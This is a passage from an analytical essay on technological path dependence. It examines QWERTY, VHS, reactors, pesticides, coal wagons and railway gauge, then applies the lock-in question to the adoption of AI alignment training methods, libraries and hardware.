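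A comparison of skilled typists on each layout is more useful to a beginner. Such an experiment would take months of training, so researchers have mostly estimated the result from the timing of finger movements. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated a skilled typist's hands on several layouts by computer. The simulated typist reached 56 words per minute on QWERTY and 58 on Dvorak, a difference of 5.4% before rounding. Dvorak was better at keeping the fingers on the home row and sharing the work between the hands. But QWERTY typists also alternate hands often, because its designers tried to prevent jams by moving letters that commonly follow each other far apart. Alphabetical layouts were 2% to 9% slower than QWERTY.

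Other researchers' estimates of Dvorak's advantage run from 2.6% to 11%. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of between 2% and 6%, and Donald Norman later told Puffert that it was about 10%. These figures are all far below the 20–40% promised in an Apple advertisement that David quoted. Norman and Fisher advised against rearranging the letters and pointed out that eliminating the RETURN key through computer editing would save at least 7%. That change to the existing keyboard could help more than a new layout, and nobody would have to relearn where the letters are.

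Dvorak is therefore probably a little better for someone learning to type, but switching is not worthwhile for someone who already types. Liebowitz and Margolis go slightly further than these estimates in concluding that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". Puffert accepts their claim that the losses from switching would exceed the gains. This would make QWERTY at most a case of second-degree path dependence, with no avoidable mistake to correct today.

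Typing speed is also unusually easy to measure, yet after decades of comparing these keyboards, people still disagree by a factor of about four over the size of the difference. Alignment methods have no agreed measure like words per minute, so a modest advantage for a rival method would be even harder to establish.

### The part of David's account that critics left alone

David's explanation of how QWERTY won does not depend on the Navy study. Even if the two keyboards were equally good, typing lessons could still have decided which became standard.

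Many popular accounts trace QWERTY's success to a single contest in Cincinnati on July 25, 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorized the QWERTY keyboard, beat Louis Taub, who hunted for keys on a rival machine called the Caligraph. In these accounts, McGurrin was the world's only touch typist, and people wrongly credited his win to the keyboard instead of his method. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many other contests. McGurrin won one in New York in August 1888 at 95.8 words per minute, but May Orr typed 95.2. In February 1889, the newspaper reported that Thomas Osborne had typed 126 words per minute in Toronto and then 142 in a five-minute demonstration in Brooklyn, both on a Caligraph.

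This is good evidence against the popular story, but Puffert points out that David gave the contest a smaller role. In David's account, the contest helped show that eight-finger touch typing worked, at a time when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the effect of this independent teaching. They argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists and supplied them with the machines. Most offices that bought typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet, so a maker with a better keyboard had an opportunity. Manufacturers ran placement services for typists as late as 1923, but Liebowitz and Margolis did not show that manufacturers offered much training while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

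Osborne's records can also support David's account. Liebowitz and Margolis infer from the fierce competition that QWERTY must have won on merit, because the other keyboards could not surpass it. But if experts typed just as fast on the Caligraph and its makers still ended up producing QWERTY machines, the supply of trained typists might explain the result better than speed does. The contests cannot show which explanation is right, because they tested machines and operators along with keyboards. Records of who taught typists in the decade after 1888, and on which machines, would be more useful.

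### A layout designed for the first machines

Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY began as an almost ideal solution to the mechanical problem Sholes faced, rather than as an accident.

In Sholes's typewriter the typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the ones most likely to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. With only 44 bars for 26 letters and all the other characters, some letters had to hang side by side, so Sholes needed neighbours that rarely follow each other in English. In a later Remington with the same basic design, the neighbouring letters form the string QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, and it is hard to think of many words that contain two adjacent letters from it.

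Kay had tested this in 2013 on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. With the QWERTY arrangement, letters on adjacent bars followed each other 146 times. With the Dvorak arrangement on the same machine, they would have done so 2,358 times, about 16 times as often. An alphabetical arrangement would have done even worse. A typist in 1873 would therefore have had far more trouble with jams on a Dvorak keyboard, even if it was easier on the fingers.

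Galbraith and Kay also argue, on weaker evidence, that Sholes and his partner James Densmore kept the principle behind the layout as a trade secret. They found only a few minor references to keyboard design in about 600 letters and other documents, and they interpret this as secrecy. They also note that Sholes's patent shows the layout in a drawing without claiming it as an invention. But the partners may have written little about the layout because they did not think it especially important. After trying a new version in November 1872, Densmore wrote that the change made "little or no difference", though it would be better to have all the machines alike.

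The letter counts are evidence against calling the design an "accident", but they don't explain why it lasted. By about 1900, typewriters that printed where the typist could see had become dominant, and the old arrangement of bars no longer mattered in the same way. These machines could still jam, but Galbraith and Kay agree that the principle behind the layout had become less critical. Even if the layout was excellent for the earlier machine, we still need to explain why people kept it for machines with different needs, and path dependence is one possible explanation.

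Galbraith and Kay found that QWERTY typists alternate hands on six of the ten most common English letter pairs and on four of the five most common three-letter sequences, which they consider a better result than Dvorak's. They also tried ten other layouts that would have prevented jams, and none did better on this measure. This suggests that QWERTY was a good choice among the layouts Sholes could have used, but fifteen letter groups are a small basis for ranking keyboards. Methods that count more aspects of typing, including Norman and Fisher's simulation, put Dvorak slightly ahead.

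Their other argument is that computer users can now change layouts in software for nothing, and hardly any do. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same point. But software removes only the cost of changing the machine, and David thought the larger expense was retraining the typist. Someone who already knows QWERTY still faces roughly 100 hours of practice for a gain of perhaps 5%. Dvorak's failure on modern computers is what one would expect whether QWERTY is as good as any other layout or slightly worse but already learned.

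### VHS and Betamax

Typewriter layouts had few powerful owners after the early years, whereas large companies competed to sell videocassette recorders from the start. Sony introduced the Betamax in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) introduced VHS in 1976. The machines were similar, but neither could play the other's cassettes. According to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), Beta had 58% of the market in 1975–77, fell behind in 1978, and sold only a quarter as many machines as VHS in 1984.

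Arthur suggested in 1990 that VHS had beaten Beta because of film rental. Rental shops stocked more films in the format with more users, and new buyers chose the format with more films. He added tentatively that if Beta's picture was better, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice.

Film rental became important only in the 1980s, after VHS already had a strong lead, so it does not explain how that lead began. Cusumano and colleagues think rental explains why Beta disappeared when it might have survived as a second format. To explain how VHS got ahead, they look at what the companies did between 1974 and 1977.

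JVC was a small firm with limited factories, so it looked for partners. It persuaded its parent company, Matsushita, and several competitors to make or sell VHS machines, and Matsushita invested in mass production. Sony was less willing to compromise. Its engineers had earlier agreed on a shared format for professional recorders, and they believed Sony had lost a chance to enter the home market sooner as a result. Akio Morita, Sony's president at the time, later called it a "mistake" not to have worked harder to build a family of companies around Betamax. By mid-1977 the ten largest consumer electronics firms had each joined one of three camps.

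The formats also differed in playing time. Sony chose a smaller cassette and JVC a longer recording, and Puffert notes that the early Sony cassettes could not hold a full American football game. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that VHS won by giving customers what they wanted. They also presented substantial evidence that Beta was not the better system for home users. Sony later lengthened its recordings, so Puffert treats its shorter playing time as a temporary disadvantage that may have had a lasting effect. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the larger VHS cassette was a permanent advantage because it held more tape, so for any given playing time the tape could run faster and give a better picture.

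Longer playing time and better alliances could have given VHS its lead, and feedback could then have enlarged it. Cusumano and colleagues found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly chose VHS because they saw others choosing it. But the evidence does not show that VHS was the inferior format, so it is a poor example of harmful lock-in even if its victory was path-dependent.

The case also shows that being first can matter very little in a fast-growing market. Japanese production of home recorders passed one million in 1978 and kept doubling every year until 1981. When sales double each year, one year's buyers outnumber all earlier buyers combined. Sony's early customers soon made up a small share of the total, and most people who would ever buy a recorder had not yet chosen.

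Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can subsidize early adopters and recover the money later. JVC did promote its VHS format successfully, and Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988. But JVC spread the format by sharing the technology with rivals, and according to an NYU Stern teaching case, this openness kept it from earning much on its investment. The most effective way to spread a technology may therefore leave its owner with little profit, which would weaken the incentive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on.

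Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, used data from the American market to test whether Betamax had passed a point of no return. Sony's countermoves interrupted the shift to VHS only temporarily, but Park found no such point in simulations. Sony could still have reversed the trend with a large enough strategic advantage. The size of the advantage it needed depended on the gap in machines already sold and on what customers expected others to buy.

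Similarly, Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found cases in which superior computer programs easily won their markets, although other economists argued that the same kind of feedback protected Microsoft from innovative competitors. Commercial programs have owners who can advertise and adjust prices, so these cases are weaker evidence about methods that nobody owns.

### Platform competition in the laboratory

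Historians cannot rerun the typewriter market with a different order of events, and they often disagree about which technology was better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, avoided both problems by creating a market in a laboratory. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), they explain that an experimenter can decide which platform is inferior, control its head start and repeat the contest.

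Eighty people played in groups of four, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. Each market lasted 15 periods. For the first five, everyone had to use one platform, usually the inferior one. After that, each player was free to choose between the platforms each period.

The payoffs resemble those of a marketplace with two buyers and two sellers. A player gains when members of the other group choose the same platform, and loses a little when the other member of their own group does. One of the payoff tables, with the entry fees of 2 for platform A and 5 for platform B already subtracted, works out as follows:

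| Who else is on the player's platform | Payoff on A | Payoff on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| One trading partner | 7 | 5 |
| One trading partner and the competitor | 4 | 2 |
| Both trading partners | 10 | 8 |
| Everyone | 9 | 7 |

Each of the four players gets 9 if they all choose A and 7 if they all choose B. But if everyone is on B, a player who moves to A alone drops from 7 to 1. Arthur's second example has the same difficulty when the adopters depend on each other's choices.

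In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, all 60 markets tipped to one platform, and it was never the inferior one. Even when the better platform arrived late and cost more to enter, it had about 90% of the market after four periods. When the inferior platform was the newcomer, some players tried it but went back within about two periods.

In another experiment, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that markets also tipped to the more efficient platform when both platforms could have survived, as long as they differed mainly in quality.

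The experiments leave out much of what is supposed to cause lock-in. Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs do not include learning by using a technology, or the growth of other products around it. A player's payoff depends only on which platforms the other three are on at that moment. Platform B does not improve as people use it, and players lose no skills by leaving it. The players also know both payoff tables before they choose, and a player who tries and fails to lead the others to A loses 6 points in a single period. Bozzo thought it would be easy to choose payoffs closer to Arthur's that made people lock in quickly.

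Hossain and Morgan therefore tested whether people can switch together to something they already know is better. But developers cannot look up how valuable an undeveloped alignment method would be if everyone used it.

Coordination can fail even without such uncertainty. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway, using the original software and instructions. With the original payoffs, they got nearly the same result. In the last of three rounds of markets, all the players were on the better platform 93% to 98% of the time.

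Heggedal and Helland then changed one payoff in the table above, raising what a player on B gets with both trading partners and no competitor from 8 to 19. In theory the change should not matter, because the situation cannot last. The competitor is alone on A with a payoff of 1 and would get 7 by returning to B. Everyone being on A is still a stable outcome and the best one for the group.

With the higher payoff, however, the better platform's share stayed below 30% for the last ten periods in markets that began with B as the monopoly. Heggedal and Helland attribute this to people's tendency to repeat what has paid well. A player who has once earned 19 on B is drawn back to it, even though the four players cannot all earn that much there.

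They had designed the experiment to rule out the explanation that coordination fails because the better platform is riskier. Hossain and colleagues had already seen one exception to their results, in which the better platform's share hovered around 50% to 60%. There the better platform was also the riskier choice for a player who did not know what the others would do. In the table above, A remains the safer choice after the change. Against three opponents who decide by tossing coins, A pays about 5.4 on average, while B pays about 3.9 with the original number and 5.25 with the higher one. Coordination still broke down, and to an extent not significantly different from that with another payoff table, in which the change did make the better platform riskier.

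Heggedal and Helland do not call these failures QWERTY outcomes, because the players mostly failed to settle on any platform, rather than settling on the inferior one. In the last round, players with the changed payoffs switched platforms between periods 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Economists have therefore shown that laboratory groups can fail to settle on a better platform, but these groups did not become locked into a worse one.

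A head start did make a difference. With the changed version of the table above, the better platform's share in the last round averaged 51% when it had started as the monopoly and only about 24% when the inferior platform had. These averages come from just five markets of each kind, and the two platforms also had different entry fees, although other comparisons in the experiment suggest the fees mattered little. Even with the original payoffs, a head start for the inferior platform slightly reduced the better one's final share, from about 99% to 93%.

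## Reactors, pesticides and railways as stronger cases

Reactors, pesticides and railways have given economists a stronger case that lock-in causes harm than Dvorak's keyboard or Betamax, neither of which was clearly much better than the product that beat it. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal, though. British railway companies could see the savings from larger coal wagons, but nobody can measure how well a reactor would work if engineers never fully developed it.

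### Light-water reactors and early cars

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat that drives the turbines. The water is also the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split more uranium atoms.

Other materials can do both jobs. Ordinary water is a worse moderator than heavy water but much cheaper, as Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains. Its hydrogen absorbs more neutrons than deuterium, the heavier form of hydrogen in heavy water, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, while a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. Graphite is another possible moderator, often with gas as the coolant. Gas can leave the reactor hotter than water does, so the turbines turn more of the heat into electricity, but a gas-cooled reactor has to be larger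 to produce the same power. Size matters much more in a submarine than in a power station on land.

Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water reactors became dominant largely because they were adopted early and developed heavily. The US Navy did the early work because it wanted reactors for submarines, and the American government then hurried the design into civilian use. In Puffert's summary of the argument, Cold War politics made demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology more valuable than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers learned from each new plant, so light water became the sensible choice for the next customer, even if another design might have been better with equal development. The trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* agrees that light water was not the obvious choice and says that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely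 to dominate. But it relies on Cowan to explain what happened, so it adds little independent support.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) offers a simpler explanation. The Atomic Energy Commission also tried heavy-water, sodium-graphite, organic-moderated and fast breeder reactors. Light water proved the most economical and reliable in experiments and demonstration plants. After the alternatives failed in the second round of demonstrations, the agency put most of its effort into improving light water.

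Light water may have done best in these trials because it was the best design, because its engineers had already spent years on submarine reactors, or for both reasons. The trials compared the designs as they were at the time, while Cowan's claim is about how they would compare after equal development. Still, a much better design might have shown some advantage in the trials. Britain also built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built heavy-water ones, yet most other countries chose light water. Cowan had scientific and engineering reasons for thinking that a rival might have been better, but this remains an estimate.

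An invented example shows why finding out whether a rival design is cheaper is expensive. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, and the cost falls by 10% each time the number of plants doubles. The 64th plant then costs 100 × 0.9^6, or about 53. A rival design is 20% cheaper for the same number of plants built, so its first plant costs 80. Its 16th plant costs 80 × 0.9^4, or about 52, which is slightly less than the 64th light-water plant. But the first 15 plants cost about 114 more in total than 15 light-water plants at 53 each.

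A country that plans to build hundreds of reactors might accept that loss, but a utility that wants one or two would not. And nobody knows beforehand that the rival is 20% cheaper. (The cost of real reactors has often risen over time, so the example illustrates the incentive and should not be read as a history of prices.)

American utilities also bought nearly all their nuclear plants between 1963 and 1975, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. A better reactor that arrived in 1980 would have found few American customers, whereas VHS could overtake Betamax because most customers had not yet bought a recorder. Ending light water's dominance would probably require a government or company to pay for a series of plants of another design.

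Early cars raise the same difficulty. Arthur describes steam, electric and petrol engines as competitors in the 1890s, and points out that each was a family of changing designs. Steam cars alone came in dozens of forms in 1904. A buyer that year could compare the models on sale but could not know what each type of engine would become after decades of work. Electric cars eventually returned, with batteries that owed much to research for portable electronics. Their return shows that progress in another industry can revive a neglected technology, but not that electric cars would have been the better choice in 1900, when those batteries did not exist.

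### Pesticides and neighbouring farms

Integrated pest management controls harmful insects partly with other insects that eat them, and uses chemicals more sparingly. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) applies the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemical control has remained dominant.

In their explanation, as Puffert describes it, wind carries pesticide from one field to the next and kills the useful insects there, so a farmer often cannot use IPM if the neighbours spray. Useful insects also move between farms, which gives a farmer another reason to do whatever the neighbours do. Farmers learn from experience in their own area too. As a result, one district can settle on chemicals while another settles on IPM.

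All the farms within reach of each other's spray have to change methods together. If each farmer has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone agrees is 59% in a group of five and about 0.5% in a group of fifty. Real farmers influence each other, so the true odds may be better, but persuading everyone becomes harder as the group grows. Davis and Harrison (1998), in *Community Action and Pest Control*, noted that entomologists had long encouraged pest management across whole areas, but that researchers had not studied what makes such collective action succeed or fail.

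Financial incentives also favour pesticides. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* points out that manufacturers sell pesticides and promote them heavily, while IPM is closer to a public good that no company can profit from. A company that owns a better technology can subsidise its first users to help it catch on, but here the companies own the incumbent. Farmers also do not pay for the harm their spraying does to others.

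How much better IPM is therefore depends on whose interests one counts. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) described growing evidence of the health risks and economic costs of heavy pesticide use. It also questioned whether chemical control could last, because many major pests had become resistant and pesticides often caused or worsened pest problems. But high-yield farming keeps fields far from any natural balance, and predators alone may not protect the crop. Spraying may be the right choice for a farm even if the district would be better off with IPM.

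Puffert reports that pests' resistance to pesticides has sometimes ended farmers' reliance on an established method, as have invasions by new pests. But many farmers respond to resistance by spraying more instead of adopting integrated pest management (IPM). The extra spraying kills more of the pests' natural enemies and makes farmers more dependent on chemicals. Australian cotton growers found that insects became resistant to newer insecticides much as they had to DDT. They responded by rotating different classes of chemical on a complicated timetable, so that no one class was in use for a full insect generation. This kept chemical control going but made it harder to manage. When an established method visibly fails, people can therefore end up repairing it instead of replacing it.

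### Britain's small coal wagons

In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen complained about the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried Britain's coal. The driver of a coal train had no control over the wagons' brakes. Before a steep descent the crew had to stop and set the handbrakes on enough wagons to hold the train back, then stop again at the bottom to release them. These trains rarely travelled faster than 25 miles per hour.

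The alternative was a larger, modern wagon that the railways owned. Puffert reports Peter Scott's estimate that replacing the old wagons and related equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. The social rate of return, which counts the gains and costs to everyone, would have been about 24%.

People at the time knew that larger wagons had advantages. In 1927, a member of Parliament asked how far 20-ton wagons had replaced small ones since the Samuel Commission reported in their favour (Hansard, 1927). The same member asked whether railway ownership had replaced private ownership, which the commission had also recommended.

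Neither change had gone far, because so many people owned part of the system. By the First World War, private owners, many of them collieries, had more than 600,000 wagons. They had built their sidings and loading equipment around the small size, and a colliery saw little reason to rebuild for the railway's benefit. The railway saved little until it had replaced a large share of the old wagons. In the 1930s the London and North Eastern Railway put a few wagons with modern brakes at the front of long coal trains, but this let the trains run only slightly faster. Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, concluded that this interdependence blocked gradual modernisation, and that the political need to compensate wagon owners made complete replacement financially unattractive.

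When a railway must pay compensation, replacing old wagons gives it a lower return than it gives the country. Suppose new wagons cost £100 and save £24 a year, a return of 24%. If the railway must also pay £100 to the owners of the old wagons, its return falls to 12%. The return to society is still 24%, because the second £100 only moves from one British firm to another. Regulation added to the problem, because the railways had to carry even outdated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavily.

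Van Vleck (1997) defended the small wagon as "neither a bad choice nor an oddity". Coal had to reach thousands of local merchants, and a village merchant might receive one wagon a week. A small wagon could carry the right amount close to the customer and so reduce expensive road delivery. On this view, critics had missed these savings because they counted only the railway's costs.

Scott replied in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) that the losses on the railway were large, and later presented evidence that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Puffert attributes much of the gap between the two estimates to their different assumptions. Van Vleck assumed a change of wagons under the same regulation and ownership, while Scott assumed changes to all three and found that much of the saving came from combining them. Scott also concluded in the 1999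 reply that the sunk costs of existing wagons and infrastructure outweighed the savings. This is hard to reconcile with a 24% return, unless the 1999 conclusion is about the railways' own accounts and the 24% is the return to society.

Some railways managed a partial change. The Midland Railway bought 66,000 private wagons between 1882 and 1902 and built over 50,000 of its own to replace them. The North Eastern Railway used its monopoly over a large coalfield to make major collieries accept a 20-ton wagon. Railways with less power over their customers offered lower rates for larger wagons, but few customers accepted.

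After nationalisation following the Second World War put the wagons under one owner, they changed more slowly than Puffert's account of a quick remedy suggests. British Railways kept ordering a small 16-ton type until it had more than 300,000 of them. Collieries and factories still had equipment that could not handle anything larger. The example in the Science Museum Group's *16-ton mineral wagon* dates from 1955, and the type disappeared only in the 1970s.

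A new way of moving coal replaced the small wagon. From the mid-1960s, "merry-go-round" trains of large hopper wagons ran between mines and power stations, loading and unloading as they moved. Planners estimated that 80 hoppers could do the work of up to 1,500 old wagons at Cockenzie power station in Scotland. Meanwhile, households were replacing coal fires with electric heaters, so the railways no longer needed to deliver single wagons to thousands of small yards. The small wagon disappeared along with small deliveries, which gives Van Vleck's argument some support and suggests that a single owner was necessary but not sufficient for the change.

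Despite these doubts, this is probably the best-documented case of a costly lock-in. Puffert thinks it appears to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard for an avoidable mistake, but he cannot be sure because Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to reform ownership and regulation. Scott (2006), in *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion of high throughput technologies*, found a similar obstacle in British coal mining. Many separate landowners held the rights to the coal, which stopped mining companies from concentrating their workings enough to use faster haulage.

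### Railway gauge

Most railway engineers have preferred a wider gauge than the standard 4 feet 8½ inches, which over half of the world's railways use. George Stephenson knew the standard gauge from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for many others. The rival team for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that the world's gauges might have been very different if that team had won.

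Engineers had several chances to reconsider the standard gauge. From the late 1830s it made more powerful locomotives hard to build, so many new regions adopted broader gauges. Better locomotive designs soon removed most of that advantage. In the 1860s narrow gauges became popular in rugged country because they allow sharper curves, which reduce the need for bridges and tunnels. But a new railway nearly always used the same gauge as the lines it connected with, whatever its engineers preferred.

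In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) used computer simulations to study how chance early choices could determine both a region's railway gauge and how far that gauge spread. According to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, nine regions with different common gauges had formed by the 1860s in North America. Its railways converted to a single standard as long-distance traffic grew and companies cooperated or merged. Other countries noticed the value of a common gauge too late to change cheaply. Spain has kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion, and Australia and Argentina each still have three gauges.

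Engineers who would choose a broader gauge today do not think the gain in operating efficiency would justify converting existing lines. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is second-degree path dependence, a regrettable result of decisions that were reasonable at the time. Having many gauges at once caused a larger loss, and people removed much of this variety where they saw a profit in it. But early choices still shaped the outcome in every important railway region, since the gauge that prevailed was always one of the earliest.

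### Features that recur

| Incumbent | Rival | Evidence that the rival was better | What held the incumbent in place | What ended its hold, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors | Engineering estimates, disputed | Head start, learning, few later buyers | A series of rival plants at somebody's expense |
| Petrol cars | Steam and electric cars | Weak for the early years | Decades of development | Better batteries, partly from other industries |
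| Chemical pesticides | Integrated pest management | Good on harm to others, less clear on farm profits | Spray drift, local learning, promotion | Resistance, or agreement across a district |
| Small coal wagons | Larger wagons owned by railways | Large estimated savings, disputed | Divided ownership, regulation, old sidings | Nationalisation, then a new way of moving coal |
| Standard gauge | Broader gauge | Engineers' opinion, modest gains | Connecting lines, cost of conversion | Nothing likely to be worth its cost |

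Haste played the clearest role in the reactor case, where a government wanted a working power station before anyone had properly compared the designs. Stephenson also chose his railway gauge without a fresh study, though more out of habit than hurry. Learning effects then strengthened the position of light water reactors and chemical pest control, but they explain little about the coal wagons, which stayed in use for a century without improving much.

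Divided ownership was the main obstacle to changing the wagons, and it also made change difficult for farmers and railway companies, because one party's choice depended on equipment or land that belonged to somebody else. A reactor buyer could choose another design without a neighbour's permission, but no rival design had a comparable record of construction and use.

The alternatives that nobody developed far enough to judge were mainly reactors and early cars. Economists can say much more about the costs and benefits of larger coal wagons and broader-gauge railways, because the wagons already existed and the railways were already running. The evidence of a large avoidable loss is therefore strongest where people knew about the alternative but could not agree to adopt it. A new alignment method is more like an untried reactor. A company could adopt it without waiting for its competitors,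 but would have to pay for years of development before learning whether it was better.

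## Accumulated know-how, software and hardware

A company that adopts a new alignment method may be able to reuse the recipes, data, software and chips it built up for the old one. Arthur's model leaves this out, because it assumes that experience with one technology does not improve its rival. The more a company can reuse, the weaker the lock-in.

Suppose the current method costs a laboratory 100 the first time and 40 the second, because it can reuse most of its earlier work. A rival method would cost 80 the first time. The rival is cheaper for a newcomer, but switching would cost the experienced laboratory an extra 40. If that laboratory already has 30 of the 80 covered by things it owns, switching would cost only 10 extra, and a modest gain in safety might justify it.

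### What a laboratory keeps after a training run

A laboratory that uses reinforcement learning for the first time must find settings that work, such as how many replies the model writes to each prompt and how far one update may change the weights. Bad settings may cause trouble only late in a long run, so finding good ones is expensive. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers compared design choices on a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They kept these first runs short because some choices made longer ones unstable. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by taking out one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, each of which would take 100 chips about a week. Anyone who reads the paper can start from ScaleRL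 without repeating the search.

The laboratory also keeps its preference data and can train next year's reward model on this year's comparisons. These comparisons lose value as models improve, because a choice between two poor replies is little help in judging two good ones.

To train a model on tasks with many steps, a laboratory needs reinforcement learning environments, such as a working copy of a website where the model can practise placing orders. It also needs graders, which check whether the model completed the task. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments. It found that a copied website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. The laboratory pays once, so a site used in ten training runs costs about $2,000 per run. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September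 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Some of this spending has to continue because an environment becomes less useful once models nearly always succeed in it.

Engineers also learn to recognise what has gone wrong. For instance, if every reply to a prompt gets almost the same score, the algorithm has no better reply to reinforce, and the fault may lie in the reward. Some of this experience ends up in software. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes a plan for the company's free training library, TRL, to detect this problem during a run and suggest a remedy. Beginners would then benefit from mistakes others made with the same method.

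### What the open libraries support

A training library is a collection of ready-made code for adjusting models. TRL offers more than 75 post-training methods. In March 2026, Hugging Face compared it with eight others, four of which appear here beside it:

| Library | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Downloads per month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
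| TRL | Yes | DPO and many others | PPO, GRPO and others | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| torchtune | Yes | DPO | PPO | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| veRL | Yes | No | PPO, GRPO and others | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | Yes | DPO and two others | PPO | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | Yes | DPO | PPO, GRPO and others | 3,600 | 9,200 |

Stars and downloads give very different estimates of a library's popularity. LLaMA-Factory has almost four times as many stars (bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub) as TRL but under 1% of its downloads. Torchtune still had 370,900 downloads a month although its last release was eleven months old. Downloads are an inaccurate count of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, while some people copy the code straight from GitHub. Hugging Face, which makes TRL and was promoting it, also acknowledged that most uses of it are private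 and hard to count. These figures show that the open libraries matter to many developers, but little about what the largest laboratories run internally.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, shows what a new method must supply to run in TRL. As Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each reply's advantage over the group:

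advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four replies score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5. Training makes the first two replies more probable and the other two less probable.

A developer provides a set of prompts, a language model that writes text one piece at a time, and a function that returns a number for each reply. The number can come from a reward model, an AI judge with written principles, or an automatic check of a mathematical answer. One example in the documentation, a function that rewards longer replies, is three lines long. This makes new ways of scoring replies very easy to try. But if a method needs a different kind of model, or its feedback can't be expressed as a score for each reply, someone has to write a new trainer.

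Hugging Face's *Experimental* describes how such a trainer can enter the library. Its developers build a prototype elsewhere, move it into an experimental section when it is ready for early users, and add tests and documentation. The maintainers promote it to the stable section once its interface has settled and there is clear interest or adoption. Until then, they may change or remove it in any release and do not promise to fix bugs promptly. This creates increasing returns to adoption on a small scale, because a method needs users to be promoted but cautious users wait until it is stable.

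The maintainers also weigh how much a method is used against the work of maintaining it, and similar methods take less work to maintain. Large parts of TRL's code for GRPO match its code for a related algorithm, RLOO, almost line for line. A small variation on an existing method is therefore easier to get into TRL than an unfamiliar one, which could help keep researchers near a local optimum. But the barrier is not very high. In March 2026, newer trainers for distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions, were still waiting to be promoted to stable. Hugging Face's project page, *TRL*, now lists a distillation trainer as stable.

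A library becomes harder to change once other software relies on it. Unsloth and Axolotl, two projects with thousands of users between them, had built directly on TRL before Hugging Face promised any stability, so TRL's developers could break both by renaming a setting. This dependence between programs is another example of David's technical interrelatedness, like the dependence between typists and typewriters.

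Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveyed 16 libraries for large-scale reinforcement learning and found that all of them share the same basic design, in which some chips generate replies continuously while others update the weights. Generating replies takes most of the time, and in a simpler setup the training chips sit idle while it happens. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 3.7 hours on one advanced chip to generate 512 long replies. Hugging Face thinks the libraries' developers reached this design independently, so it is probably just good engineering.

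The shared design makes some changes much easier than others. Several libraries treat scoring as a replaceable part, so developers can swap the judge without changing anything else. By contrast, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found that training its V3.2 model reliably required extra information from the chips that write the replies, including which parts of the network had handled each word. Passing this information on would require a breaking change to the data flow of every library in the survey, so even a modest improvement can take a lot of work if it alters what the two groups of chips exchange.

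### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available software and hardware can make a research idea win even if it is no better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the long neglect of deep neural networks, which now underlie all large language models. Backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight, dates from 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but most researchers did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades later.

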